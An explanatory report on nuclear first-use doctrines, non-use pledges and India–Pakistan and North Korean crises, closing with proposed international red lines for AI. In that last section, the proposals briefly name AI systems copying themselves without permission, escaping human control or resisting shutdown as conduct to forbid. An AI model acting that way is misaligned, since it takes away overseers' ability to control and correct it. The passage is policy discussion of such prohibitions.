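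Defence officials soon wanted that option back. In 1996 the United States signed a protocol promising not to use nuclear weapons against members of the African nuclear-weapon-free zone. The White House then announced that the promise would not limit its options if a member attacked with weapons of mass destruction. It based this on the legal doctrine of "belligerent reprisal", which allows a state to answer an unlawful act with an otherwise unlawful act of its own, if the response is proportionate and needed to stop the violation.

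Barack Obama's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review partly closed this loophole. The United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against treaty members that kept their non-proliferation obligations, even if they used chemical or biological weapons. It would respond to such an attack with devastating conventional force instead, though it reserved the right to reconsider the promise if biological weapons became more dangerous. The promise did not cover nuclear-armed states or states in breach of their obligations.

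The first Trump administration's review, in 2018, repeated the assurance word for word, as the Arms Control Association reported. Like its predecessor, it reserved nuclear use for "extreme circumstances". But it added that these could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", a category that covers, without being limited to:

- attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States, its allies or its partners
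- attacks on American or allied nuclear forces
- attacks on the command systems of those forces, or on the systems that warn of an attack and assess it

Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defence secretary, said this clarified long-standing policy and called it "stabilizing", according to *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018). A specialist writing for NTI, a research organisation in Washington, thought the new sentences made the two reviews differ dramatically in what counts as extreme. The wording supports the critics. "Infrastructure" could include a power grid, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal* took the passage to cover a debilitating cyberattack. Warning satellites can also help conventional forces, so an enemy might attack one without intending to affect the nuclear balance.

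As a candidate, Joe Biden said that the sole purpose of American nuclear weapons should be to deter nuclear attack and, if necessary, retaliate for it. His administration's 2022 review considered sole purpose and no first use but adopted neither, though it kept sole purpose as a future goal. TheBlaze's *Pentagon changes postwar policy to allow nuclear strikes against non-nuclear threats* quotes the review's statement that the weapons also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". Contrary to what the headline implies, the United States had never limited itself to using nuclear weapons only in response to nuclear attacks.

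The second Trump administration has dropped the goal but otherwise changed little. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby told senators that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term "was very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). The current strategy review has not changed that policy. Liang notes that both the 2018 and 2022 texts allow the United States to use nuclear weapons first in response to a non-nuclear strategic attack.

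### Russia, Britain, France and China

The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises set their limits in different places.

| Country | Non-nuclear attack that might bring a nuclear reply | Assurance to states without nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A "significant non-nuclear strategic attack" | Treaty members that keep their obligations |
| Russia | Chemical or biological attack, or a conventional attack that critically threatens sovereignty or territory | Treaty members, unless they attack together with a nuclear power |
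| United Kingdom | Undefined "extreme circumstances of self-defence", including defence of NATO | Treaty members not in serious breach, but open to review |
| France | An attack on undefined "vital interests" | Treaty members that keep their obligations, subject to self-defence |
| China | None | Every state without nuclear weapons, with no conditions |

The Soviet Union promised no first use in 1982, and Russia withdrew the promise in 1993, when its conventional army was in decline. Under its 2020 doctrine, Russia might use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack that threatened "the very existence of the state". Putin signed a looser version on 19 November 2024, two days after news broke that Biden would let Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia. Under the new version, a conventional attack need only pose a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia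 or its ally Belarus. The conditions for nuclear use also include reliable warning of a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones across the border.

Another clause treats aggression by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear power takes part or gives support. When Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, Russia promised not to use nuclear weapons against it unless it attacked in alliance with a nuclear power. The new clause, plainly written with Ukraine in mind, stretches that exception to cover a country that receives Western arms. But Ukrainian troops were already occupying part of Kursk when Putin signed, which by any ordinary reading was a threat to Russian territory, and Russia went on fighting with conventional weapons.

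Britain describes itself as "deliberately ambiguous" about when, how and on what scale it would use nuclear weapons. Since 2021 it has also reserved the right to revise its assurance to non-nuclear states if chemical weapons, biological weapons or new technologies with a comparable impact make this necessary. France keeps the option of firing a nuclear warning shot, which it would not repeat, to tell an enemy that it has reached French vital interests. In an October 2022 interview, President Emmanuel Macron said that a Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine would not involve those interests, and critics complained that he had told Moscow too much.

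On the day of its first nuclear test, in October 1964, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first "at any time or under any circumstances". It still holds to this pledge and has proposed a treaty in which the five powers would promise each other the same. American planners doubt the pledge partly because nobody can verify it. Sugden, in *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare*, points out that China has not disclosed how it would respond if American conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces. Its concept of "active defence" allows it to strike once it has determined that an enemy means to attack. For decades China kept a small arsenal and stored warheads apart from their missiles, which fits the pledge. It is now building a much larger force, some of it ready to launch quickly, which fits the pledge less closely but doesn't contradict it.

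### The commitment trap

Sagan bases his objection to ambiguous threats on how deterrence works. An attacker holds back if the punishment, multiplied by the chance of suffering it, outweighs the expected gain. A threat therefore deters only by making a nuclear reply seem more likely. Sagan lists five things that affect an enemy's estimate of that likelihood: the interests at stake, the risk of counter-retaliation, the leader's general reputation, the legitimacy of the reply, and the damage to the leader's reputation if he or she threatens and then does nothing. A speech can hardly change the first four, so it works through the fifth, by giving the president a new reason to carry out the threat.

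Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enemy has a 20 percent chance of using chemical weapons in a war, and that a president who has made no nuclear threat has a 5 percent chance of responding to a chemical attack with nuclear weapons. The overall chance of nuclear use is 1 percent. If the president then threatens a nuclear response, suppose the chance of a chemical attack falls to 10 percent, but the chance of a nuclear response to one rises to 30 percent. The overall chance of nuclear use triples to 3 percent, even though a chemical attack is half as likely. The threat would have to reduce the chance of a chemical attack to about 3 percent to keep the chance of nuclear use at 1 percent.

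Sagan's main example of the commitment trap, in which a leader's warning makes it harder to do nothing later, is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. When it did, he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." But because he had given the warning, he thought that doing nothing would increase the risks.

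Some attacks could happen despite a believable threat. The threat may come after the enemy has decided to attack, as in Cuba. The enemy may keep the attack small, hide its source or try to frame a third country. A frightened enemy may also authorize officers in advance to use chemical or biological weapons if a nuclear strike destroys the capital, and those officers could act on a false report. Sagan cites evidence that Saddam gave such authority in 1991.

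The French strategist Bruno Tertrais argued in 2009 that an ambiguous policy does not trap a government into using nuclear weapons, because it promises nothing, and that no American president would use them merely to protect a reputation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on No First Use* (2009) answers that Tertrais relied on reputation himself when he warned that allies would lose faith in America if it promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Officials also find it hard to stay ambiguous. In March 1998 the general commanding American nuclear forces told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" if rogue states used weapons of mass destruction, although that was not the policy.

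The Gulf War supports Tertrais more than Sagan acknowledges. When Iraq burned the oil fields, Bush did not feel obliged to use nuclear weapons or even to remove Saddam. Obama also did not carry out a threat, though his was conventional. He had called chemical weapons a "red line", but when Syria used nerve gas in 2013, he settled for an agreement to remove its stockpile. Presidents can back down from vague threats and from some fairly clear ones. But neither man had explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons, and a president who had would find it much harder to back down if nerve gas then killed thousands of Americans. As Sagan warned, the revelation that Bush was bluffing could push a successor to make such an explicit threat.

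Supporters of ambiguity also argue that the United States cannot reply in kind to chemical or biological attacks because it has given up those weapons. Ruling out a nuclear reply may therefore make such attacks, or a cyberattack on hospitals and power stations, look less dangerous to the attacker. The U.S. Department of Defense wrote in its 2018 review that enemies must see "no possible benefits" in non-nuclear aggression. The argument is strongest for a biological attack that could kill as many people as a nuclear one. It is weak for cyberattacks, whose source is often uncertain for weeks and whose effects are rarely comparable. Sagan (2023), in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, still wants to replace calculated ambiguity. He had earlier proposed a firm promise of devastating conventional retaliation, which a president would be much more willing to carry out.

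### What leaders have said together

Nuclear powers have also made statements jointly, most of them shorter and vaguer than their national policies.

| Occasion | Who agreed | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva summit, November 1985 | Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev | "A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought"; neither side will seek military superiority |
| Geneva summit, 16 June 2021 | Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin | Reaffirmed the 1985 sentence and began talks on arms control and reducing risks |
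| Joint statement, 3 January 2022, ahead of a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference | Leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States | Affirmed the same sentence; nuclear weapons should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war" |
| G20 summit in Bali, 15–16 November 2022 | The G20, including six nuclear-armed states | "The use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible" |
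| Meeting in Lima, 16 November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | "The need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |

The 1985 sentence does not rule out first use, because a government could sincerely sign it while believing that one small nuclear explosion would end a conventional war. The 2022 statement is even more permissive, because it allows nuclear weapons to serve as a deterrent against "aggression" of any kind. Only the Bali declaration condemns threats to use nuclear weapons. Taken literally, that rules out deterrence too, but none of the six has changed its policy to match. The G20 repeated the Bali sentence in New Delhi in September 2023.

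The Lima commitment covers only the final decision. In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" that decision, which would include the analysis a leader relies on. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects governments' statements since then. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human involved "in all cases" in informing and carrying out the president's decisions. Russia reported that human judgement plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces. But the governments have not agreed on a definition of human control and are not negotiating one. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) reported in September that American and Chinese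 experts had proposed a shared definition in unofficial talks, but official adoption has been slow.

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had a chance to go further at their review conference in New York, which ended on 22 May 2026. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft of the final document included no first use, human control over nuclear weapons and stronger language on legally binding assurances to non-nuclear states. By the fourth revision, negotiators had removed or weakened all of these but kept the sentence from 1985.

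Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five nuclear powers, though they disagreed about much else, "worked together to methodically eliminate" more specific commitments. Oddly, these included a commitment to human control, which all five had separately endorsed in some version. Each government can decide what a promise in its own words means, whereas a conference text would have given 186 other states a basis for complaint.

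Even the weakened draft failed, because the United States insisted on a line saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons and Iran refused to accept it. Iran had already lost a passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear plants. It was the third such conference in a row to end without agreement. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the five powers' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously. No government rejected the 1985 sentence, and the American delegate said his country had been ready to accept the draft.

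### Do the words restrain anyone?

Putin's government joined the statement of 3 January 2022 and invaded Ukraine 52 days later. Putin began making nuclear threats the same day, and on 27 February he ordered his nuclear forces into a "special mode of combat duty". The statement did not visibly restrain him, but he had not clearly broken it, since Moscow could describe its threats as deterring an attack by NATO. In early November the Russian foreign ministry declared that it remained fully committed to the statement. A pledge compatible with such conduct gives little protection, though Moscow's wish to be seen to honour it suggests that a reputation for nuclear recklessness was damaging.

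Objections from China and India, whose trade Russia needed, may have mattered more. On 26 October 2022 India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told his Russian counterpart that neither side should resort to nuclear weapons. On 4 November Xi told the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, in Beijing that the world should oppose their use or threat. In December William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi's and Prime Minister Narendra Modi's concerns were having an effect on the Russians. Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state, said in January 2025 that there was reason to believe China had told Russia, "Don't go there."

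The timing of the public statements only modestly supports this. Putin said on 27 October that a nuclear strike in Ukraine would make no political or military sense, a day after Singh's call but eight days before Xi spoke in public. Modi had told Putin in September that this was not an era of war, but he did not mention nuclear weapons, and the worst threats came later. If China's influence was decisive, it must have come through private messages, and no record of those is public. Burns and Blinken may have seen intelligence about them, but they also had a reason to praise Beijing and Delhi, since praise might encourage them to do the same again.

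Russia might well have held back in autumn 2022 without any word from its partners, because American warnings, the orderly retreat from Kherson and the small military value of a strike all weighed against nuclear use. The partners' objections probably made nuclear use less attractive, though outsiders cannot measure by how much, and they did not stop the threats. Russia accepted the Bali declaration in November 2022, but two years later it published a doctrine that lowered its stated threshold for using nuclear weapons, while China and India kept buying its oil.

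## Does the tradition bind India, Pakistan and North Korea?

Most of the evidence for a nuclear taboo comes from the United States. The tradition of non-use was already more than fifty years old when India and Pakistan openly became nuclear powers in May 1998. North Korea first tested a weapon in 2006. India had campaigned against nuclear weapons since the 1950s, but none of the three took part as a nuclear power in the Cold War crises and arms talks that shaped the tradition. Pakistan and North Korea also have a reason to threaten first use, because they expect to be the weaker side in a conventional war, as NATO did in the 1950s.

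The tradition could bind a government in several senses. The government may endorse the taboo publicly, for example by calling nuclear use unthinkable, but this is the weakest evidence because such statements are easy to make. It may plan as if nuclear use were exceptional, keeping few weapons ready to fire and limiting the circumstances in which it would fire them. Or it may have given up a nuclear strike that would have helped it, as Israel perhaps did in 1973.

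### Pakistan

Pakistan lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh, in a war with India in 1971. Noor (2023), in *Pakistan's Evolving Nuclear Doctrine*, traces the country's nuclear programme to that defeat and to India's first nuclear test in 1974. Pakistan has always refused to promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

The nearest thing to a published doctrine comes from Khalid Kidwai, the general who ran Pakistan's nuclear forces for nearly fourteen years. In January 2002, when the Indian and Pakistani armies were facing each other after a terrorist attack on India's parliament, he told two visiting Italian physicists when Pakistan would use nuclear weapons. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, list his four conditions:

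- India attacks and takes a large part of Pakistan's territory
- India destroys a large part of its land or air forces
- India strangles its economy
- India destabilises it politically or creates large-scale subversion inside the country

Yusuf and Zeb think Kidwai meant to reassure Western governments that Pakistan would not use nuclear weapons early in a war. Their reading is plausible for the condition about loss of territory, but the other conditions are vague. Nobody outside Pakistan knows how many aircraft make up "a large part" of its air force, or whether a naval blockade would count as strangulation.

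The 2002 confrontation also led Pakistan to develop smaller weapons. India's reserve formations had taken more than a month to reach the border, so Indian strategists began discussing a plan called Cold Start, in which brigades would make shallow attacks within days. They hoped these attacks would be too limited to justify a nuclear reply. Sood (2026) reports in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* that Indian officials denied adopting the plan, although the army chief said in 2017 that it existed. Pakistan responded with the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 70 kilometres that could hit an Indian column on or near the border.

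The Nasr is part of a policy that Pakistan calls "full spectrum deterrence". In *Message for ACDC/ISSI Seminar*, Kidwai (2023) described the policy as covering tactical, operational and strategic weapons, with ranges from zero metres to 2,750 kilometres. The Shaheen III missile has the longest range. The zero-metre range made some analysts wonder whether Pakistan was planning nuclear landmines or artillery shells. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, Kidwai has called the tactical weapons "weapons of peace", on the theory that they keep India from attacking at all.

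After India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, Kidwai still maintained that the policy left no space for aggression below the nuclear threshold, according to APP's *Pakistan’s nuclear capability, cornerstone of its national security*. India had just bombed Pakistani air bases, so he was wrong if he meant that nuclear weapons prevent every attack. He may be right that they prevent an invasion. But the Nasr would be a poor way to stop one, because a few small nuclear weapons would struggle to destroy dispersed armoured troops, and Pakistan might have to detonate them on its own soil.

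Pakistan's custody arrangements are more cautious than its doctrine. Outside analysts think it normally stores warheads separately from their missiles. Yusuf and Zeb call this a "recessed" posture, meaning that Pakistan would have to take several steps before it could fire. They find no public evidence that it began taking those steps in any of the five crises between 2001 and 2025 that they studied. The National Command Authority, a committee of ministers and military chiefs chaired by the prime minister, decides on nuclear use, but in practice the army dominates. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 strengthened the army's position by creating a commander of strategic forces, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation.

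The Nasr makes central control harder, because its crews have to operate near the front. Pakistani officials say the central authority controls these weapons too. In a fast-moving war, though, that authority would have to send out warheads early or risk having none in place when it wanted them.

### India

In the nuclear doctrine it published in January 2003, India's government promised not to use nuclear weapons first and said that its retaliation would be "massive". But it kept the option of a nuclear response to a major biological or chemical attack on India or on "Indian forces anywhere". India could therefore use nuclear weapons first against an enemy that had used only nerve gas on its troops, even if those troops were inside Pakistan. Only a civilian council chaired by the prime minister can authorise nuclear use.

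Sood, a former Indian diplomat, writes that India does not distinguish between tactical and strategic nuclear weapons and wants them only to deter nuclear threats. This restraint also suits India's interests, because India has stronger conventional forces than Pakistan, and its more powerful neighbour, China, has also promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

India's promise of massive retaliation has the same weakness as NATO's in the 1950s. Pakistani planners may doubt that India would destroy cities in reply to one Nasr missile fired at Indian tanks on Pakistani soil. Some Indian strategists have therefore argued for proportionate replies, or for destroying Pakistan's nuclear weapons before it can launch them.

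Ministers have added to doubts about India's pledge of no first use. In November 2016 the defence minister, Manohar Parrikar, asked why India should bind itself, then said this was his personal opinion. In August 2019 Rajnath Singh, by then defence minister, said that India had kept to the pledge so far but that the future would depend on circumstances. The government has not changed the doctrine. Public opinion might not stop it from doing so, since most Indians in the survey about Kashmir were willing to use nuclear weapons first.

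India's newer weapons can be used more quickly. Like Pakistan, it had between 160 and 180 warheads in the 2024 estimates that Sood cites, and it long kept them apart from their missiles. It is now storing mobile missiles in sealed canisters so that they take less time to prepare, and it has put into service missile submarines, which can't collect their warheads after a war has begun. These weapons make it more likely that India could retaliate after a surprise attack, which supports a no-first-use policy, but they also remove some of the delay that made earlier crises safer.

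### North Korea

North Korea's parliament passed a law on nuclear weapons in September 2022. AKIpress' *North Korea declares being a nuclear state* cites South Korean reports on the conditions for using them, which include an attack with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, an attack on the country's leaders, nuclear command or strategic sites, and a threat to the state's existence. For several of these, the threat of an attack is enough. The law also allows nuclear use when needed to stop a war from expanding or to gain the initiative in it. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* points out that this vague wording would permit first use against a country without nuclear weapons. The law also calls nuclear weapons a last resort, but a government using them to gain the initiative would not wait until then.

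North Korean law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the system for commanding the country's nuclear forces. This is meant to deter an enemy from trying to win a war by killing the country's leader, Kim Jong Un. South Korea has plans to do that, and to destroy the North's missile launchers before they can fire.

In 2026, *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*, in The News, presented this provision as part of a recent revision and quoted the historian Andrei Lankov, who called the American and Israeli killing of Iran's leaders "the wake-up call". The Iran war may have made the danger seem more urgent, but it cannot explain the provision itself, which Smith (2022) described in *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law* when the law passed, more than three years before the war.

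North Korea amended its constitution in March 2026 and posted the full text online in November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate authority to use them to the state's nuclear command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) considers the reference to delegation new. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) disagrees, finding that the 2022 law already provided for delegation and that practice has probably not changed. 38 North's reading seems better, because a strike after Kim's death always required somebody else to carry it out. Under either reading, officers who had lost contact with Pyongyang might have to judge whether Kim was dead or only out of reach.

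North Korea's weapons also suggest that it plans for more than retaliation after an invasion. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) puts the arsenal at 60 to 100 weapons in July 2026, with enough material for 7 to 18 more each year. North Korean forces have rehearsed tactical nuclear strikes on South Korean air bases, ports and command centres, and on 12 October 2026 they tested an upgrade to a tactical ballistic missile (Cole, 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*). Missiles that can destroy ports and airfields would be most useful early in a war, before American reinforcements arrived.

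North Korea's conduct in crises provides little evidence of whether the tradition binds it. It sent troops to help Russia in Kursk but has not fought a war of its own since 1953. In 2010 an international investigation blamed it for sinking a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors, and later that year its artillery killed four people on a South Korean island. In September 2026 a landmine wounded three South Korean soldiers, and North Korea denied South Korea's finding that it had made the mine. None of these incidents gave North Korea anything close to a reason to use a nuclear weapon.

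### Kargil, 1999

India and Pakistan have fought each other repeatedly since 1998. In spring 1999 Pakistani soldiers posing as Kashmiri militants crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied heights near the town of Kargil. From there they threatened the road that supplies Indian troops in Ladakh. India attacked uphill, at altitudes of 14,000 to 16,000 feet, and lost more than 500 soldiers. Its air force joined the fighting under orders not to cross the Line of Control, even though this made it harder to bomb the Pakistani positions and their supply routes.

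On 30 May Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad, said his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal" to defend its territory. Two days later a spokesman denied that Ahmad had meant nuclear weapons. Bruce Riedel, an American official at the time, later wrote that intelligence had picked up Pakistani preparations to deploy nuclear weapons. Pervez Musharraf, who commanded Pakistan's army, denied moving any, and wrote in his memoirs that Pakistan's nuclear capability was not yet operational. India also denied moving its own weapons. The Americans may have seen preparations involving missiles or aircraft and assumed that warheads would follow.

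President Bill Clinton took the danger seriously. When Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington in early July to ask for help, Clinton told him to withdraw. Pakistan was already losing ground, and China had also advised a return to the earlier positions. The fighting ended on 26 July.

Pakistan accepted defeat, but only in an operation it had started on India's side of the line. A nuclear strike to keep a few mountain posts would have risked Indian retaliation against Pakistani cities. India showed clearer restraint, though only in its use of conventional force, by keeping its aircraft on its own side even though some lives were lost as a result.

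### Balakot, 2019

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed more than 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed responsibility. Twelve days later Indian aircraft bombed what India called the group's training camp near Balakot, in Pakistan proper. It was the first Indian air strike beyond Kashmir since 1971. India claimed it had killed more than 350 militants, but satellite images showed little damage.

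Pakistan struck back the next day. It said it aimed its missiles to land about 500 yards from Indian military targets. In the air battle that followed, it shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot. The National Command Authority met the same day, and a military spokesman told reporters, "I hope you know what the National Command Authority means". This was the closest either government came to a public nuclear threat.

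The most alarming reports may have been wrong. India reportedly prepared to fire missiles if Pakistan did not return the pilot, and Pakistan told Western ambassadors that an Indian missile unit had moved towards the border. Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Indian officials believed Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack. Pakistan's army chief told John Bolton, the national security adviser, that India had moved its nuclear weapons first. Pompeo said American diplomats needed a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war.

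Sood doubts parts of Pompeo's account, and Yusuf and Zeb write that Pakistani leaders never thought India would put nuclear warheads on the missiles. Sood and Moeed Yusuf, who was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, have opposite loyalties and disagree about much of the crisis, so their shared scepticism about a nuclear alert is fairly persuasive. Both governments also had a reason to exaggerate the danger, since fear of nuclear war was the surest way to involve Washington. Pakistan released the pilot on 1 March.

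### May 2025

Gunmen killed 26 people, mostly Hindu tourists, near Pahalgam in Kashmir on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and suspended the treaty under which the two countries share the Indus rivers. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir, including the headquarters of two militant groups in Punjab, Pakistan's political and military heartland. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft.

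The two sides then attacked each other with drones and missiles for three days. On 10 May Indian missiles hit air bases across Pakistan, including one at Chaklala, next to Rawalpindi and close to the headquarters of the organisation that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan also attacked Indian bases that day.

Neither government made an explicit nuclear threat. But Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, called a meeting of the National Command Authority and then cancelled it, according to Yusuf and Zeb. His defence minister announced that no meeting had taken place. On 8 May Vice-President JD Vance called the war "fundamentally none of our business". The next evening he telephoned Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, about the danger of a dramatic escalation, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio soon spoke to both sides. A ceasefire began on the afternoon of 10 May. Donald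 Trump has since claimed to have prevented a nuclear war, while India insists that it agreed the ceasefire directly with Pakistan.

### A strong tradition or a shrinking margin?

These crises can be read as evidence that the tradition restrains India and Pakistan. Yusuf and Zeb find that provocative nuclear statements became less common over the series of crises, even as the fighting grew worse. Pakistan's foreign minister, Abdul Sattar, said in 2001 that any use of nuclear weapons "should be inconceivable for any state". Pakistan also stayed calm in March 2022, when India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed well inside Pakistani territory.

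But fear of retaliation would explain the same conduct. India and Pakistan can destroy each other's cities, and neither has been close to losing a major war since 1998. Luck has also helped. During the 2008 Mumbai attacks, a jailed al-Qaeda member telephoned Pakistan's president, pretended to be India's foreign minister and threatened an attack. Pakistan's military prepared for war before American officials confirmed that the call was a hoax.

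The other reading is that each crisis has raised the level of conventional force. India kept its aircraft behind the Line of Control in 1999 and did not attack after the Mumbai killings. It publicised ground raids across the line in 2016, bombed a site beyond Kashmir in 2019, and hit major air bases in 2025. Afterwards Modi said that India would treat terrorism as an act of war and would not give in to "nuclear blackmail", so a future government that used less force would look weak.

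This trend is compatible with a strong tradition. If Indian leaders are confident that Pakistan will not use nuclear weapons over a limited attack, they can risk a larger one. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox, in which smaller wars become less risky to start when nuclear war seems unlikely. Pakistan relied on the same logic at Kargil. But India cannot know how large an attack would lead Pakistan to use nuclear weapons, which makes each larger attack dangerous. By May 2025 India had damaged part of Pakistan's air force and threatened its water supply. This moved it closer to meeting two of Kidwai's four conditions, though it apparently met neither.

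Outside mediation has so far made up for poor communication between India and Pakistan, but it also rewards alarming signals. If the United States stays out longer in the next crisis, Pakistan may have to send stronger signals to get American attention, and India would have to decide whether they were meant for Washington or for Delhi.

### In what sense are they bound?

| State | Speaks the language of the taboo | Plans as if nuclear use were exceptional | Has given up a useful nuclear strike |
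|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | Mostly, with an exception for chemical and biological attack | Not shown |
| Pakistan | Usually, despite some threats | Partly: cautious storage, but battlefield weapons for early use | Not shown |
| North Korea | Yes, alongside frequent threats | Hardly: broad conditions and rehearsed tactical strikes | Not shown |

North Korea declared its opposition to nuclear war in a 2022 law, and its government calls itself a "responsible" nuclear power. These statements are weak evidence of what Kim believes, but they suggest that he expects other governments to think worse of a state that treats nuclear weapons as ordinary. Dulles had much the same expectation when he complained about the taboo.

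India offers the best evidence of restraint among the three countries, because it has chosen not to build battlefield nuclear weapons even though Pakistan has them. But India has not needed such weapons, and no Indian leader is known to have rejected a nuclear strike that would have rescued a failing campaign. Pakistan's leaders would have to choose whether to launch such a strike if Indian armour broke through towards Lahore, which is about 25 kilometres from the border. North Korea's leaders would face the same choice in any war that threatened the regime, and if they believed missiles were on the way to kill them, they might have only minutes to decide.

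## What red lines have been proposed for AI?

A red line for AI is a proposed prohibition that would apply no matter what anyone could gain by crossing it. Scientists, campaigners and some politicians have called for many since 2024, but governments have agreed on very few.

Some proposals would forbid people to use AI for particular purposes, such as mass surveillance of public places. Others concern the system's own behaviour, so developers would have to build systems that refuse to carry out such surveillance even when a user demands it. A few would forbid companies to build certain systems. These limits need different kinds of enforcement. Investigators can look into a harmful use after it happens, but a ban on a behaviour works only if developers can show in advance that their system will not behave that way. A ban on building requires outsiders to know what companies are training.

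### The Global Call

The broadest proposal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. The call urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

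The call's organisers give examples of red lines but leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats, and the call does not endorse any particular one. Their examples of forbidden uses include giving AI authority to launch nuclear weapons, killing people with weapons that no human meaningfully controls, and scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Their examples of forbidden behaviour include an AI system helping someone develop weapons of mass destruction or copying itself without human permission. They would also prohibit systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them.

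Leaving the list open probably made the call easier to sign, but it postponed the hardest work. In the following six months the organisers held six workshops in five countries with officials, researchers and company staff. They report that the same six dangers came up independently each time:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- offensive cyber capabilities
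- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- harm to children

"Independently" is too strong a word, since the same campaign convened all the workshops. People can also agree that something is dangerous without agreeing on what to forbid.

Governments had not reached the agreement by early December 2026. On 19 November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, President Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The organisers' detailed plan for the end of the year was more modest than their public demand. They hoped for either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing ministers to begin them.

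### What the law already forbids

The European Union has the most developed prohibitions. Its 2024 AI Act bans practices including subliminal manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring and some uses of face recognition and other biometric data. The bans took effect in February 2025. National authorities can investigate suspected breaches and fine a company up to 7 percent of its worldwide turnover.

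The EU AI Act's prohibitions limit how AI is used, and some have exceptions. Police may use live face recognition in public for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover AI in nuclear command.

International texts are weaker. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The Council of Europe opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires its parties to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban, but does not itself ban any.

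### Nuclear decisions and nuclear command

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed limits for the United States and China in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

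*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) summarises proposals by Jiang and Sisson. Jiang would bar AI from deciding independently to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems autonomously, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Sisson would allow only humans to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command and communications or on strategically important infrastructure.

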